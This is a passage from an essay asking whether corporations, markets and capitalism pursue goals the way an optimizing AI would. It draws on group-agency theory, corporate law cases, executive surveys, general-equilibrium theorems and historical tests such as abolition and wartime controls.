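The board's majority positions contradict one another even though each director's views are consistent. A majority believes that demand will grow, and a majority believes that the loan is affordable. The board has agreed that these two facts would justify the factory, but a majority votes against it. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma.

The board can avoid contradicting itself by choosing which questions to vote on. If it votes on demand and the loan and lets those results settle the decision, it builds the factory although two of the three directors oppose it. If it votes only on the factory, it doesn't build, but it can't justify that decision by the majority views on demand and the loan.

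The choice can also matter in the other direction. Pettit's essay *Groups with Minds of Their Own* borrows a legal example in which a defendant gets a retrial if either the earlier evidence was inadmissible or the confession was forced. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. Two of the three judges therefore favour a retrial, but a majority rejects each ground. The defendant gets a retrial if the judges vote on the outcome, but not if they vote on each ground separately.

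When a decision depends on three conditions, a group that reasons from its majority views can adopt a policy that none of its members wants. Futility Closet's *The Discursive Dilemma* (2016) describes three employees considering whether to give up some pay for a safety measure. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. If each doubts a different condition, two of the three accept each condition, but all three reject the sacrifice.

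List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. The forum post *Individual Rationality Needn’t Generalize to Rational Consensus* summarizes the theorem. Roughly, when questions are linked as P, Q and "P and Q" are, no voting rule can do all of the following:

- accept any consistent set of opinions that the members might hold;
- count every member equally;
- settle each question in the same way, using only the votes on that question;
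- always produce a complete and consistent set of answers.

Groups that need to be consistent usually give up the third condition and let some answers depend on others. A board does this when the budget it approved in January limits what it can vote for in June. The board's position on a question can then differ from what most directors think. So if a corporation has aims of its own, they are in its budgets, targets and approval rules as much as in the minds of its members.

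List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, says an agent needs beliefs, goals and the capacity to act on both, as well as consistency. He argues that firms and states meet these conditions, on the grounds that social scientists can't make sense of their behaviour without crediting them with aims. Physicists believe in electromagnetic fields for a similar reason, and both beliefs are provisional. The argument doesn't cover pedestrians on a street, or even workers on strike, because their individual aims explain what they do together.

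List concludes that group agents are a special case of AI, running on social rather than electronic "hardware". This defends Stross's "almost literally" better than the Chinese room does, because even if the people inside know exactly what they are doing, the company's procedures can combine their judgments into a decision that none of them would have made alone.

A sceptic can reply that individual aims often explain the board's behaviour too. Suppose the board votes on P and Q, and director B, who opposes the factory, pretends to doubt that demand will grow. P now fails by two votes to one, so the board rejects the factory. Someone who treated the board as an agent would report that it had become pessimistic about demand, when in fact one director had outmanoeuvred another. List's argument is most convincing where a company would act much the same whoever held the jobs in it, as when an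 insurer handles a routine claim, and least convincing when a few powerful people are fighting, as they were at Apple in 1985.

Even where List's argument succeeds, it doesn't establish what a company's aims are. He writes that a profit-maximizing firm may fit economists' model of a perfectly self-interested agent better than any human does, but we can't infer from this how many firms maximize profit.

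### What the law asks of directors

Many people think the law settles the matter by obliging directors to maximize profit, and they usually cite *Dodge v. Ford*. In 1916 Henry Ford stopped paying special dividends, although his company had far more money than it needed for its ordinary business. He wanted to build an enormous new plant and cut the price of his cars, and he let it be known that he thought the company had made too much money. John and Horace Dodge, who owned a tenth of the shares, sued. In 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court held that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders" and ordered a dividend of about $19 million. But it let Ford go ahead with the plant, on the grounds that judges aren't experts in business.

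In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court ruled that directors who choose the for-profit form must promote the company's value for its stockholders. eBay owned 28 per cent of Craigslist, a website whose classified advertisements are mostly free. The two men who controlled the rest had adopted a plan to stop eBay from ever gaining control, which they said would protect Craigslist's public-spirited culture. The court struck down the plan but didn't order Craigslist to charge for more advertisements.

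Courts leave directors this much freedom because of the business judgment rule, the presumption that directors act in the company's best interests. Anyone who sues them has to prove otherwise. In 1968 an Illinois court applied the rule to the Chicago Cubs, a baseball team that was losing money and the only one in the major leagues without lights for night games. Its president, Philip Wrigley, thought baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would harm the neighbourhood. A shareholder sued, and the court dismissed the case because he hadn't alleged fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest.

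The rule is weaker when somebody wants to buy the company. As Kuipers recounts, the Delaware Supreme Court decided in *Unocal* (1985) that a board resisting a takeover must show that the bid is a threat and that its response is reasonable, though it may consider the effects on employees, customers and the community. The duty to maximize is strictest once a sale is inevitable. The court held a year later, in *Revlon*, that directors must then get the highest price for the shareholders.

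Lawyers still disagree about directors' duties during the rest of a company's life. Lynn Stout, a law professor, argued that her colleagues should stop teaching *Dodge v. Ford*. In 2015 Leo Strine, then chief justice of Delaware, replied to views like hers that directors must treat stockholder welfare as the only end and may consider other groups only as a means to it. Kuipers takes a similar position but is more hopeful, because long-term shareholder value can justify a lot. For instance, a company that owns coastal property could defend large investments in slowing climate change. Doctorow was wrong to call the duty a lie, since judges have stated it more than once, but they seldom enforce it against an honest board.

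Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Since 2013, the state has let firms register as public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic is one. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this balance, not the people the benefit is meant to help.

The second change concerns deals in which a director or controlling shareholder has a personal interest, such as selling the company something they own. A law known as SB 21, enacted in March 2025, stops courts from blocking such a deal or awarding damages over it if it falls within a "safe harbor" (Cooley, *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments*, 2026). *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (Larkin, Micheletti and colleagues, 2026) advises companies that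 want to be sure of this protection to get approval from an informed committee of directors with no stake in the deal, from minority shareholders with no stake in it, or from both. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the law on 27 February 2026.

SB 21 makes it harder for ordinary shareholders to challenge the people who control a company, so it weakens the group whose interests were supposed to define the company's goal. It doesn't address whether a company may favour its workers or the environment. According to Cooley, many observers thought legislators were trying to win back companies that were considering moving to other states. *Open for Business* (Bell, Kristy and colleagues) mentions the ruling alongside *In re Tesla*, in which the same court restored a huge pay package for Elon Musk that a lower court had cancelled. By then Tesla had moved its incorporation to Texas. If companies can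 choose which state's law governs them, that law is partly a product of what their managers want, so it can't fully explain what they want.

### Good enough, by several measures

Since the law leaves managers so much discretion, we have to look at how they use it. Richard Cyert and James March's *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) describes a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders and others who want different things. The members never fully settle their differences, and instead set targets for production, stock levels, sales, market share and profit. Managers attend to these targets one at a time, and look for better methods mainly when they miss one. Cyert and March's colleague Herbert Simon had coined "satisficing" for this way of choosing, in which people stop searching once they find an option that is good enough.

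One of their examples was a department store. To price an ordinary item, a buyer divided its cost by 0.6 and moved the result to the nearest price ending in 95 cents. An item that cost the store $9 therefore sold for $14.95. Rules like this predicted about 95 per cent of a sample of the store's regular prices to the penny. A firm maximizing its profit would also have considered how many customers it would lose by charging more.

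Economists' well-known answer to such findings comes from Milton Friedman, who pointed out in 1953 that an expert billiards player makes shots as if he had solved the equations of motion, though he hasn't. The store's rule may likewise have lasted because it earned about as much as any other rule would have. Whether it did depends on how strictly competition eliminates firms with worse rules, which can't be learned from the buyers' habits alone.

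Executives' own accounts are harder to reconcile with maximizing. In *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives, most of them chief financial officers, and asked how much value their firms would sacrifice to keep reported profits from rising and falling from quarter to quarter. Among those at public companies, 22 per cent answered none, 52 per cent a small amount, 24 per cent a moderate amount and 2 per cent a large amount. The last three groups make up the paper's best-known figure, 78 per cent. Graham and colleagues call this an admission of sacrificing long-term value, but the question was hypothetical, and two-thirds of the 78 per cent chose "small".

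Another question was more specific. The company's investors require a return of 12 per cent, and near the end of a quarter it gets the chance to invest in a project that returns 16 per cent and is no riskier than the rest of the business. On $100 invested for a year, the project would earn $4 more than investors require, so a firm that maximized its value would always accept. But the project lowers this quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share:

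| Earnings per share without the project, when analysts expect $1.90 | Earnings with the project | Average chance of accepting |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

Missing the analysts' forecast caused the drop from 80 to 59 per cent. The last row surprised Graham and colleagues, because executives who cared only about meeting the forecast would have no reason to turn down a good project when their company was already going to miss by 50 cents. So the executives were neither maximizing the firm's value nor simply aiming for the forecast.

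Reported earnings are a proxy for a company's value, but the two can easily differ because accounting rules treat most research as a cost in the year a company pays for it, while the resulting products may not earn anything for a decade. In one survey, about 80 per cent of executives said they would cut spending on research, advertising, maintenance and the like to reach an earnings target. One company made an unexpected gain of $400 million from selling a business, and paid for financial contracts that let it spread the gain over the next ten quarters, reporting $40 million in each.

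The executives thought their choices were rational. Investors expect a well-run company to find the last cent or two needed to meet its earnings target, so they take a small miss as a sign of serious hidden trouble and sell the shares. Graham and colleagues allow that giving up some value may be the best choice for a manager facing such investors. On this account, companies maximize something closer to the current share price than to long-term profit. This probably isn't the full explanation, because about 86 per cent of the private companies in the survey, which have no share price to protect, would also have sacrificed value for smoother earnings. However, there were fewer than 50 of these companies, and some may have wanted to reassure their banks.

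Only about a tenth of the executives whom Graham and colleagues approached took part, and survey answers may differ from what people do. Executives have little reason to exaggerate this fault, though, so the true figures could be higher. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2006) also claimed, in *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, that companies chasing earnings targets destroy more value than recent high-profile frauds had. That is difficult to check because the question about smooth earnings let executives answer "small" or "moderate" but didn't ask for a sum of money.

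### The quiet life

Managers may also want things for themselves. This is an example of what economists call the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to pursue your interests. Shareholders are the principals, and one of their defences is the hostile takeover, in which someone who thinks the company could earn more buys it and replaces the managers.

In the 1980s many American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan compared factories whose parent companies gained this protection with factories whose parents didn't. The protected companies closed fewer old plants but also opened fewer new ones. They paid higher wages, especially to white-collar staff, and their productivity and profitability fell. If managers had wanted to expand and only shareholders had held them back, the protected companies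 should have grown, so Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded in 2003 that many managers would rather enjoy "the quiet life" than expand their companies.

Xavier Giroud and Holger Mueller later found that the laws hurt companies' performance only in industries with little competition. This supports the suspicion that pressure to maximize comes largely from outside the firm. But the evidence isn't settled. Jonathan Karpoff and Michael Wittry argued in 2018 that other laws, court rulings and companies' own defences also affected how safe managers were, and that accounting for these factors changes some results of such studies.

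A paperclip machine would keep making paperclips without supervision, but the managers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study pursued profit less when they faced less outside pressure. If they are typical, a corporation has several aims, and profit is the one that outsiders enforce. This makes it hard to apply Bostrom's argument that an agent will resist changes to its goals, because a coalition with several aims has no single top goal to protect. The people in control can change those aims, as they do when they turn an ordinary company into a public benefit corporation.

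Yet a company that settles for "good enough" can still end up pursuing profit hard, because its targets can rise. In Cyert and March's theory, firms raise their targets after meeting them. Some finance chiefs interviewed by Graham and colleagues avoided reporting very high earnings because analysts would expect as much the next time. A firm whose target rises by 8 per cent a year has to double its profit in about nine years, even if nobody there tries to work out the maximum.

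Investors can also enforce the pursuit of profit when managers try to change a company's goals. In June 2020 the shareholders of Danone, a French food company, voted by more than 99 per cent to write social and environmental aims into its statutes. Its shares did worse than those of its rivals, some investment funds demanded a change, and in March 2021 the board removed Emmanuel Faber, the chief executive who had championed the aims. Danone kept them in its statutes.

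## Whether markets and capitalism as a whole pursue goals

Anyone who credits a corporation with aims can locate them in its board, budget and approval rules, but a market has none of these. Hayek, whose account of prices Land and Andreessen both use, thought that the aims belonged to the people in the market. *Kinds of Order in Society* (Hayek, 1981), first published in 1964, describes a society as a multitude of people who adjust their activities to one another, which lets each of them pursue their own ends. According to Online Library of Liberty's *The Best of the OLL #18*, he counted the business firm as a "constructed" order, which people create deliberately to meet particular needs. A market is a spontaneous order, which grows out of millions of separate dealings. He later argued that such an order has no common purpose and serves many separate ends that nobody can rank on a single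 scale.

If Hayek is right, premise (1) is false for markets on the strong reading. It could still be true on the weak reading, because something can optimize without having a purpose, and economists have found a measure that markets maximize, up to a point.

### What a market maximizes

Negishi (1960), in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, proved that a perfectly competitive market in equilibrium, where prices balance supply and demand, maximizes a weighted sum of its consumers' utilities. A person's utility is a number for how well off they are by their own standards.

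Suppose Ann owns 10 sacks of wheat and 6 rolls of cloth, and Ben owns no wheat and 4 rolls of cloth. Each one's utility is ln(wheat) + ln(cloth), where ln is the natural logarithm, so each spends half their income on each good, whatever the prices. Since there are 10 units of each good, supply meets demand when a sack costs the same as a roll. At that price Ann's property is worth 16 sacks and Ben's is worth 4. Ann sells Ben two sacks for two rolls, which leaves her with 8 of each good and him with 2 of each.

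Suppose a planner owned everything and wanted to maximize 0.8 × Ann's utility + 0.2 × Ben's utility. The planner would hand out wheat until one more sack would add the same amount to this sum whether Ann or Ben got it. This happens when 0.8 divided by Ann's wheat equals 0.2 divided by Ben's, so she gets 8 sacks and he gets 2. The same rule applies to cloth, so the planner chooses the same allocation as the market.

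Negishi's weights are inversely proportional to each person's marginal utility of income, the extra utility that one more unit of income would bring them. This is 2/16, or 0.125, for Ann and 2/4, or 0.5, for Ben. The inverses are 8 and 2, the same proportions as 0.8 and 0.2. His proof uses a rule that corrects the weights when people's shares cost more or less than the goods they own. With equal weights, for example, the planner would give both people 5 of each good. Each share would cost 10, but Ann owns goods worth 16 and Ben owns goods worth 4, so the rule raises Ann's weight and lowers Ben's. Negishi showed that some set of weights needs no correction, because everyone's share costs exactly as much as the goods they own.

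The weights therefore depend on who owns what. If a land reform or an inheritance tax moved 3 sacks and 3 rolls from Ann to Ben, the weights would be equal:

| Ann owns (wheat, cloth) | Ben owns | Ann after trading | Ben after trading | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 6 | 0, 4 | 8, 8 | 2, 2 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| 7, 3 | 3, 7 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

In both cases the price is one roll per sack, and Ann sells two sacks for two rolls. Someone who watched only the trading couldn't tell that the market was now maximizing something different.

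This objective is odd because an economist works out its weights from the equilibrium, whereas a paperclip maximizer has its goal before it looks for ways to achieve it. GAMS, a maker of optimization software, publishes a sample model of this kind and warns that a single optimization can't solve it. The weights depend on incomes, incomes depend on prices, and prices depend on the outcome.

Garg, Tao and Végh (2024) describe a classical result that is an exception. It applies when buyers arrive with fixed sums of money and have what economists call homogeneous utility functions, where doubling everything a person consumes multiplies their utility by a fixed amount. The market then maximizes one function that an economist can write down in advance, the weighted geometric mean of the buyers' utilities, though the weights are still the buyers' shares of the money. If utility is the square root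 of wheat times cloth, for instance, Ann's utility is 8 and Ben's is 2, and the mean is 8^0.8 × 2^0.2, or about 6.1. An equal division would give only 5.

Negishi's theorem also tells us little about where a market is heading. Under his assumptions, any outcome in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing maximizes some weighted sum of utilities. Saying that a market maximizes such a sum therefore means only that its members have no mutually beneficial trades left, though that is still an achievement.

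Commenting on the theorem, Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that the market gives the greatest weight to the desires of people with the least need. Economists sometimes use the same weights when advising governments. Elizabeth Stanton criticized their use in climate models because they freeze the existing distribution of income between rich and poor regions. Equitable Growth explains that with logarithmic utility, the models in effect multiply each person's gain or loss by their wealth before adding up. If this weighting is the market's goal, it is set by property law, and a legislature could change it. Ann might lobby against the change, but the market itself could not.

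### Why a crowd needn't choose like a person

Ann's and Ben's demands are unusually easy to add together because they have the same tastes. Suppose instead that Ann owns all 10 sacks of wheat and uses four sacks for every roll of cloth, while Ben owns all 10 rolls and uses four rolls for every sack. If one sack trades for one roll, she wants 8 sacks and 2 rolls and he wants 2 sacks and 8 rolls, so demand equals supply.

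If the price of wheat doubles, Ann, who owns the wheat, is richer and wants 8.9 sacks. Ben is no richer and cuts back to 1.7. Together they want almost 10.6 sacks, but there are only 10. The higher price creates a shortage, which will push the price up further instead of back to where it was.

Ann and Ben's joint choices are also inconsistent. At the old price, they could together have afforded 10.6 sacks and 8.9 rolls, but they took 10 of each. At the new price, they could have afforded 10 of each, but they want 10.6 sacks and 8.9 rolls. A single person with consistent preferences would not choose this way, although Ann and Ben each have consistent preferences.

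In the 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that such behaviour is quite general. Their theorem concerns excess demand, the amount of each good that people want at given prices minus the amount that exists. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, explains that only three properties carry over from sensible individuals to the total:

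- Total excess demand changes smoothly with prices, without jumps.
- Its value at current prices is zero, because people can spend only what they have.
- Only relative prices matter, so doubling every price changes nothing.

Any pattern of excess demand with these properties could come from some collection of consistent consumers, at least as long as no price gets too close to zero. So even if everyone in a market had a stable goal, we couldn't infer that the market did.

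Many economic models avoid the problem by treating the whole economy as one "representative" consumer. Kirman thinks this approach deserves "a decent burial". People's combined choices resemble those of one person only in special cases, such as when everyone has the same tastes and divides their spending in the same way whether rich or poor. In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Jackson and Yariv (2015) likewise find that a representative agent whose preferences average the population's exists only under strong restrictions on individual utility functions.

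Even when a representative exists, it can be a poor guide to what anyone wants. Kirman reports an example by Michael Jerison in which the representative prefers one situation to another although both people it stands for prefer the second. According to *Individual vs. Aggregate Preferences*, an economy in which everyone likes taking risks can behave in total as though it disliked them. These results show that a system can behave as if it had preferences that its members don't share, and a critic of capitalism could welcome that. But these preferences are a summary that economists fit to the totals. Jerison's representative doesn't act on the two people in his example, who still get what they chose.

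The theorem establishes what could happen, not what usually does. Petrol stations sell less when petrol costs more, and Kirman himself thinks that variety among consumers may make total demand better behaved. Still, the claim that the market as a whole has a stable goal needs evidence from actual markets, because it doesn't follow from the rationality of the people in them.

### Preferences that depend on who is rich

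John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued that the world's financial markets don't have a utility function, because a market's response to an offer depends on which traders hold the wealth. A common argument in his field implies that they should have one. According to that argument, a system that others can't exploit must act as if it maximized a utility function, and outsiders can't reliably extract free money from financial markets.

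*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates this with peppers and mushrooms. In a simplified version, Alice cares twice as much about peppers as about mushrooms (her utility is 2 ln(peppers) + ln(mushrooms)), and Bob cares twice as much about mushrooms as about peppers. Their market contains 60 of each, and an outsider offers 30 peppers for 30 mushrooms. If Alice owns nearly everything, the market accepts, since she would rather have 90 peppers and 30 mushrooms. If Bob owns nearly everything, the market refuses and would accept the opposite trade. The total stock is the same in both cases, so no ranking of total stocks can predict both responses.

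The market doesn't rank the two distributions of wealth either. Every trade needs the consent of the people making it, so trading never moves the market from a world where Alice is rich to one where Bob is, or the reverse.

Wentworth later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he says Soares convinced him he had overlooked contracts. In his new example, John and David are choosing a pizza and swap one topping for another only if neither objects. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but of the three toppings, John likes anchovy least and David likes it most. John therefore vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. If each gives up his veto, they can get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. They can also use a lottery to decide how often each veto lapses, so that they eat anchovy as often as before but sometimes get pepperoni instead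 of mushroom. Both are then better off, and together they have a complete ranking of toppings, as a single agent would.

Soares makes the same point about markets. Suppose an outsider offers a trade that costs Alice 1 pepper and gives Bob 2 mushrooms, and another that costs Bob 2 mushrooms and gives Alice 3 peppers. Alice would veto the first trade and Bob the second. But if they accept both and Alice gives Bob a pepper, each ends up with one more pepper than before. Soares expects sufficiently smart traders to find such arrangements and so together become something like an agent, with preferences about who gets what.

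Real markets manage this only some of the time. People buy insurance, and firms sign long contracts that bind them to deals they may later regret. But many bargains that could benefit everyone never happen. When a country lowers its tariffs, for example, the gains to consumers and exporters are usually large enough to compensate the workers who lose their jobs, but governments have seldom compensated them in full. Soares grants that many present-day optimizers are bad at taking sure gains. Wentworth lists weaknesses in the new argument too, such as its assumption that the parties agree about which offers are likely to come along.

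Even if Soares is right about future markets, the goal he describes would be a compromise among the traders' own wishes, weighted toward those with more to bargain with. This could be very unfair to people with nothing to trade, but it is unlike the goal of a machine built to make paperclips that nobody wants.

### Order without anyone trying

Wentworth and Soares both discuss traders who want to gain. *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) studies traders without that motive. The experiment grew out of a course on program trading that Sunder started at Carnegie Mellon University after the 1987 stock market crash, which many people blamed on computerized trading (Sunder, 2023, *The importance of structural rationality*). Twelve students traded an imaginary good on screen, six as buyers and six as sellers. Each seller knew only their own costs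 (one would pay $34 to supply a first unit and $46 for a second), and each buyer knew only what the good was worth to them. Economic theory predicted a price between $82 and $86, and prices soon settled in the low eighties.

Sunder then asked the students to write programs to trade for them. The programs were less steady but reached the same range. The students wanted to compete against a program of his, so he and Dan Gode wrote one with a single line of code. A seller asked for a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer bid a random price between zero and the good's value to it. These traders had no memory and didn't learn or try to maximize anything. Their only constraint was never offering to trade at a loss.

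Prices in this market swung more widely but still came close to the predicted range. The traders captured about 99 per cent of the largest possible total gain from trade, virtually the same share as the students. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for errors in their software and found many, but none changed the result.

This happens because of how the auction works. A buyer to whom the good is worth $150 can bid up to $150, so it often outbids one to whom it is worth $60. Likewise, sellers with low costs often undercut the others. The goods therefore tend to go from the sellers with the lowest costs to the buyers to whom they are worth most, although no program is designed to bring this about. When Gode and Sunder let the programs trade at a loss, prices fluctuated without settling.

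The result depends on details of the auction. In a simplified model, Gode and Sunder found that efficiency could fall to about 80 per cent if the market contained an unlimited number of buyers and sellers who would not trade in an efficient outcome. In the original simulation, each sale cancelled all standing offers, so everyone drew new random prices. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* reports that without this feature, a rule against losses no longer makes the auction efficient, and learning helps a great deal.

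This is good evidence for the weak reading of premise (1). A market can steer goods towards an outcome that scores high on a measure without any participant aiming at that outcome or even trying to get rich. But the steering here comes from rules that people wrote and can rewrite. The measure also adds up gains without regard to who receives them. Gode and Sunder's programs traded under existing wants and costs and never invested in new production, whereas critics of capitalism mostly worry about growth.

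### Selection and its limits

Accumulation is a better candidate for the goal of capitalism as a whole. In Marx's formula M–C–M′, investors use money to make more money, with no stopping point, and he held that competition forces this aim on them. Armen Alchian also used competition to explain why firms look as if they were seeking profit. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), he imagined thousands of travellers who leave Chicago by car, picking their roads at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows this can predict that after a while the only cars still moving will be on that road, although no driver chose it for its petrol. Firms that lose money disappear in the same way, whatever their owners intended.

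Alchian's condition for a firm's survival was only a positive profit. Friedman went further in his "as if" defence of profit maximization, arguing that firms which don't maximize their returns are unlikely to survive. Sidney Winter added in 1964 that selection favours profitable methods only if successful firms keep using them and grow at the expense of others. If a firm makes a fortune by luck and then changes its methods, its success does nothing to spread the old ones.

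Within these limits, selection can explain why firms that reinvest come to dominate an industry where size cuts costs. It explains much less about capitalism as a whole, and the philosopher Jon Elster's criticism of Marxist social science helps show why. Elster objected to functional explanations, which account for an institution by its benefits to something else. Suppose somebody says that schools insist on punctuality because factories need punctual workers. The benefit to factories may be real but coincidental. It explains the schools' practice only if there is some mechanism through which it keeps the practice going. Factory owners might sit on school boards, for example, or towns with unpunctual schools might lose their factories.

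G. A. Cohen, a defender of Marx, replied that we can have evidence for a functional explanation before we know the mechanism. People had good reason to think that birds have hollow bones because such bones help them fly, even before Darwin explained how that could be. This is fair, but the evidence came from many species whose bones varied with their way of life, and we have no comparable population for capitalism as a whole. There are millions of firms, and they fail all the time, but there are only about two hundred national economies, which copy one another and rarely disappear. Rivalry between countries pushes governments towards growth, since rich states can buy more weapons, but this selection is weak compared with bankruptcy.

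The objection applies to claims that capitalism created the welfare state to save itself from revolution. Some politicians did have this motive. Bismarck hoped social insurance would draw German workers away from socialism. But where nobody had it, the welfare state's usefulness to capitalism doesn't explain why it exists. Defenders of the market make the same mistake. *The Tradition of Spontaneous Order* criticizes writers who regard institutions as functional merely because they have survived, and praises the Austrian economist Carl Menger for avoiding this.

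### What the system does when something is in its way

Daniel Dennett's test for goals doesn't require a mechanism. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he argued that a thing has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behavior by treating it as a rational agent, and if we would miss something by describing it in other ways. A chess program passes this test because the practical way to predict its move is to ask which move would help it win. A lectern doesn't, because we already know it will stay where it is without supposing that it wants to.

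In 1963 President Kennedy proposed a tax that made it more expensive for foreigners to borrow in New York. Someone who thought of capital as an agent seeking returns would have predicted that the lending would move elsewhere, and so would someone who thought only of bankers seeking profits. Much of it moved to London, where the Eurobond market grew up. The first description is shorter, which is some advantage on Dennett's view, but it leads to no predictions that the second doesn't.

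The London example suggests a stricter test, which William James described in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings move towards a magnet as Romeo moves towards Juliet. If someone puts a card in between, the filings press against it and stay there, but if someone builds a wall between the lovers, Romeo climbs it or goes round. A system with a goal reaches the same end by a new route when something blocks the old one. For the test to be fair, we have to name the end in advance. If that end is the accumulation of private capital, several large obstacles in history can serve as tests.

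The United States government stopped the production of civilian cars in February 1942 and decided what the factories would make instead. Britain taxed profits above a pre-war standard at 100 per cent. Between 1941 and 1943 private investment in the United States fell by more than half, while the government paid for much of the new plant. Companies lobbied for good terms and many did well out of the war, but getting round the controls didn't restore anything close to the private accumulation that was lost. Accumulation resumed after 1945, but this is weak evidence of persistence, because the governments themselves removed the controls and sold many of the plants to private firms. Where a government kept control of industry, as the Soviet Union did, private accumulation stayed small for sixty years.

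If capital's goal covers both the controls and their removal, nothing governments do could count as evidence against capital having that goal. This is the problem with replying that the state was acting for capital all along, even if victory did serve accumulation in the long run. Land's definition of capital has the same defect.

When Britain freed the slaves in most of its colonies in the 1830s, it paid the owners £20 million, about 40 per cent of the government's annual spending. Planters then looked for other cheap labour, and over the following decades more than a million people left India under contracts that bound them to work for years on plantations overseas. In the American South, landowners turned to sharecropping, which often kept freed families in debt, and states leased out convicts. Of all the examples, this one looks most like the pursuit of a goal, because employers found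 other ways to get cheap labour when slavery was abolished.

But people planned the new routes. John Gladstone, who owned estates in British Guiana, arranged for one of the first groups of Indian workers to go there. Many planters also failed, and Jamaica's sugar output fell by roughly half in the decade after emancipation. In the United States, Philipp Ager, Leah Boustan and Katherine Eriksson found that slaveholding families lost far more wealth than equally rich neighbours, but that their sons had almost entirely caught up by 1900. They suggest that marriage and connections to other elite families helped. Such ties are enough to explain the recovery without supposing that capitalism has goals.

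It is also unclear whether slavery or abolition better served capital. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain turned against slavery when it no longer served British capitalism. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the slave trade was still flourishing when Parliament abolished it. If Drescher is right, Parliament acted against a profitable business under pressure from people who thought it was evil. Investors had money both in cotton mills that bought slave-grown cotton and in wage-paying industries that competed with plantations for funds.

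**Labour law.** Britain's Factory Act of 1833 banned children under nine from most textile mills and sent inspectors to enforce limits on older children's hours. Marx describes how some owners moved children between shifts to confuse the inspectors. When shorter hours became hard to avoid, owners ran the machines faster and bought better ones. Later employers moved factories to countries with weaker laws, or called their workers contractors. Profits survived all this, so accumulation passes the test. But the history is hard to reconcile with the view that the system aims at squeezing workers, since people in rich countries now work at least a third fewer hours a year than in 1870 and earn several times as much. The goal that persisted was a positive return on investment, which is compatible with very different lives for everyone else.

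Behaviour of this kind can't show whether the goal belongs to the system or to the people in it. If the front door of a theatre jams during a fire, the crowd leaves by the side door, but only because each member wants to get out and looks for another exit. To show that capitalism has a goal of its own, we would need cases where the system changes course to reach a goal that the people in it aren't seeking. List's argument for group agency in firms depends on such a gap between the group and its members. In the cases here, planters, mill owners and bankers sought the returns themselves.

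Marx's argument that competition forces owners to accumulate capital, even if they would rather not, is the best attempt to show that capitalism has a goal separate from those of its participants. It does explain accumulation that nobody wants. But a firm's rivals press it to accumulate whether or not total capital is growing, and they don't press harder when the total falls short of the supposed goal. The 1930s, when investment collapsed, are a fair test of this.

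### What a feedback loop lacks

Land bases his case on positive feedback, which also drives fires and bacterial colonies. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow argued that purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, in which a system compares its position with a target and corrects the difference. A heat-seeking missile does this, and so does a person reaching for a glass. A fire has no target. It spreads faster when there is more fuel, but it does not seek out more when it burns low.

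Capitalism contains some negative feedback, such as the cycle of wages and profits that Mau describes, which regulates profit like a thermostat. But this feedback holds profit near a level, while the critics' claim is about a quantity that grows without limit. The feedback can also take a very long time to correct profit.

Elster also argues in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) that natural selection keeps whatever works better now, while an agent can accept a loss for a larger gain later because it can foresee that gain. Investors often do this. Amazon opened in 1995 and made its first annual profit in 2003, and its shareholders funded it in the meantime because they expected larger returns later. A theory that treats capitalism like a fire therefore leaves out the foresight that makes it so productive.

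However, this foresight operates at the scale of a firm or a fund. Between 1929 and 1932 private investment in the United States fell by more than 80 per cent, and factories stood idle for years while people nearby wanted work. No law or army had blocked accumulation. Each company that cancelled a new plant was sensibly protecting itself because its customers had stopped buying, but the cancellation took customers away from other companies. If all of them had kept building, many could have gone on selling to one another's workers. An agent that controlled those companies and aimed at accumulation would have had good reason to keep them building.

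## How far profit-seeking departs from the public good, and how well it is corrected

A company can make money by selling people something they want or by shifting some of its costs onto others. Economists call these shifted costs externalities, a term for any cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and is missing from its price. Whether profit-seeking is badly misaligned depends on how large these costs are relative to the benefits, and on how soon anyone manages to stop them.

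### What three industries knew

Two American surgeons linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939. Much stronger evidence followed in 1950, and according to *Molecular mechanisms of the preventable causes of cancer in the United States*, scientists considered the link proven by 1954. In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds, surveyed the research for his employer and concluded that it tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer.

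John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm, convinced the chief executives of the largest American tobacco companies that they would do better to support science than to shun it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. In 1954 the executives set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which paid for research and drew attention to scientists who doubted the link between smoking and cancer.

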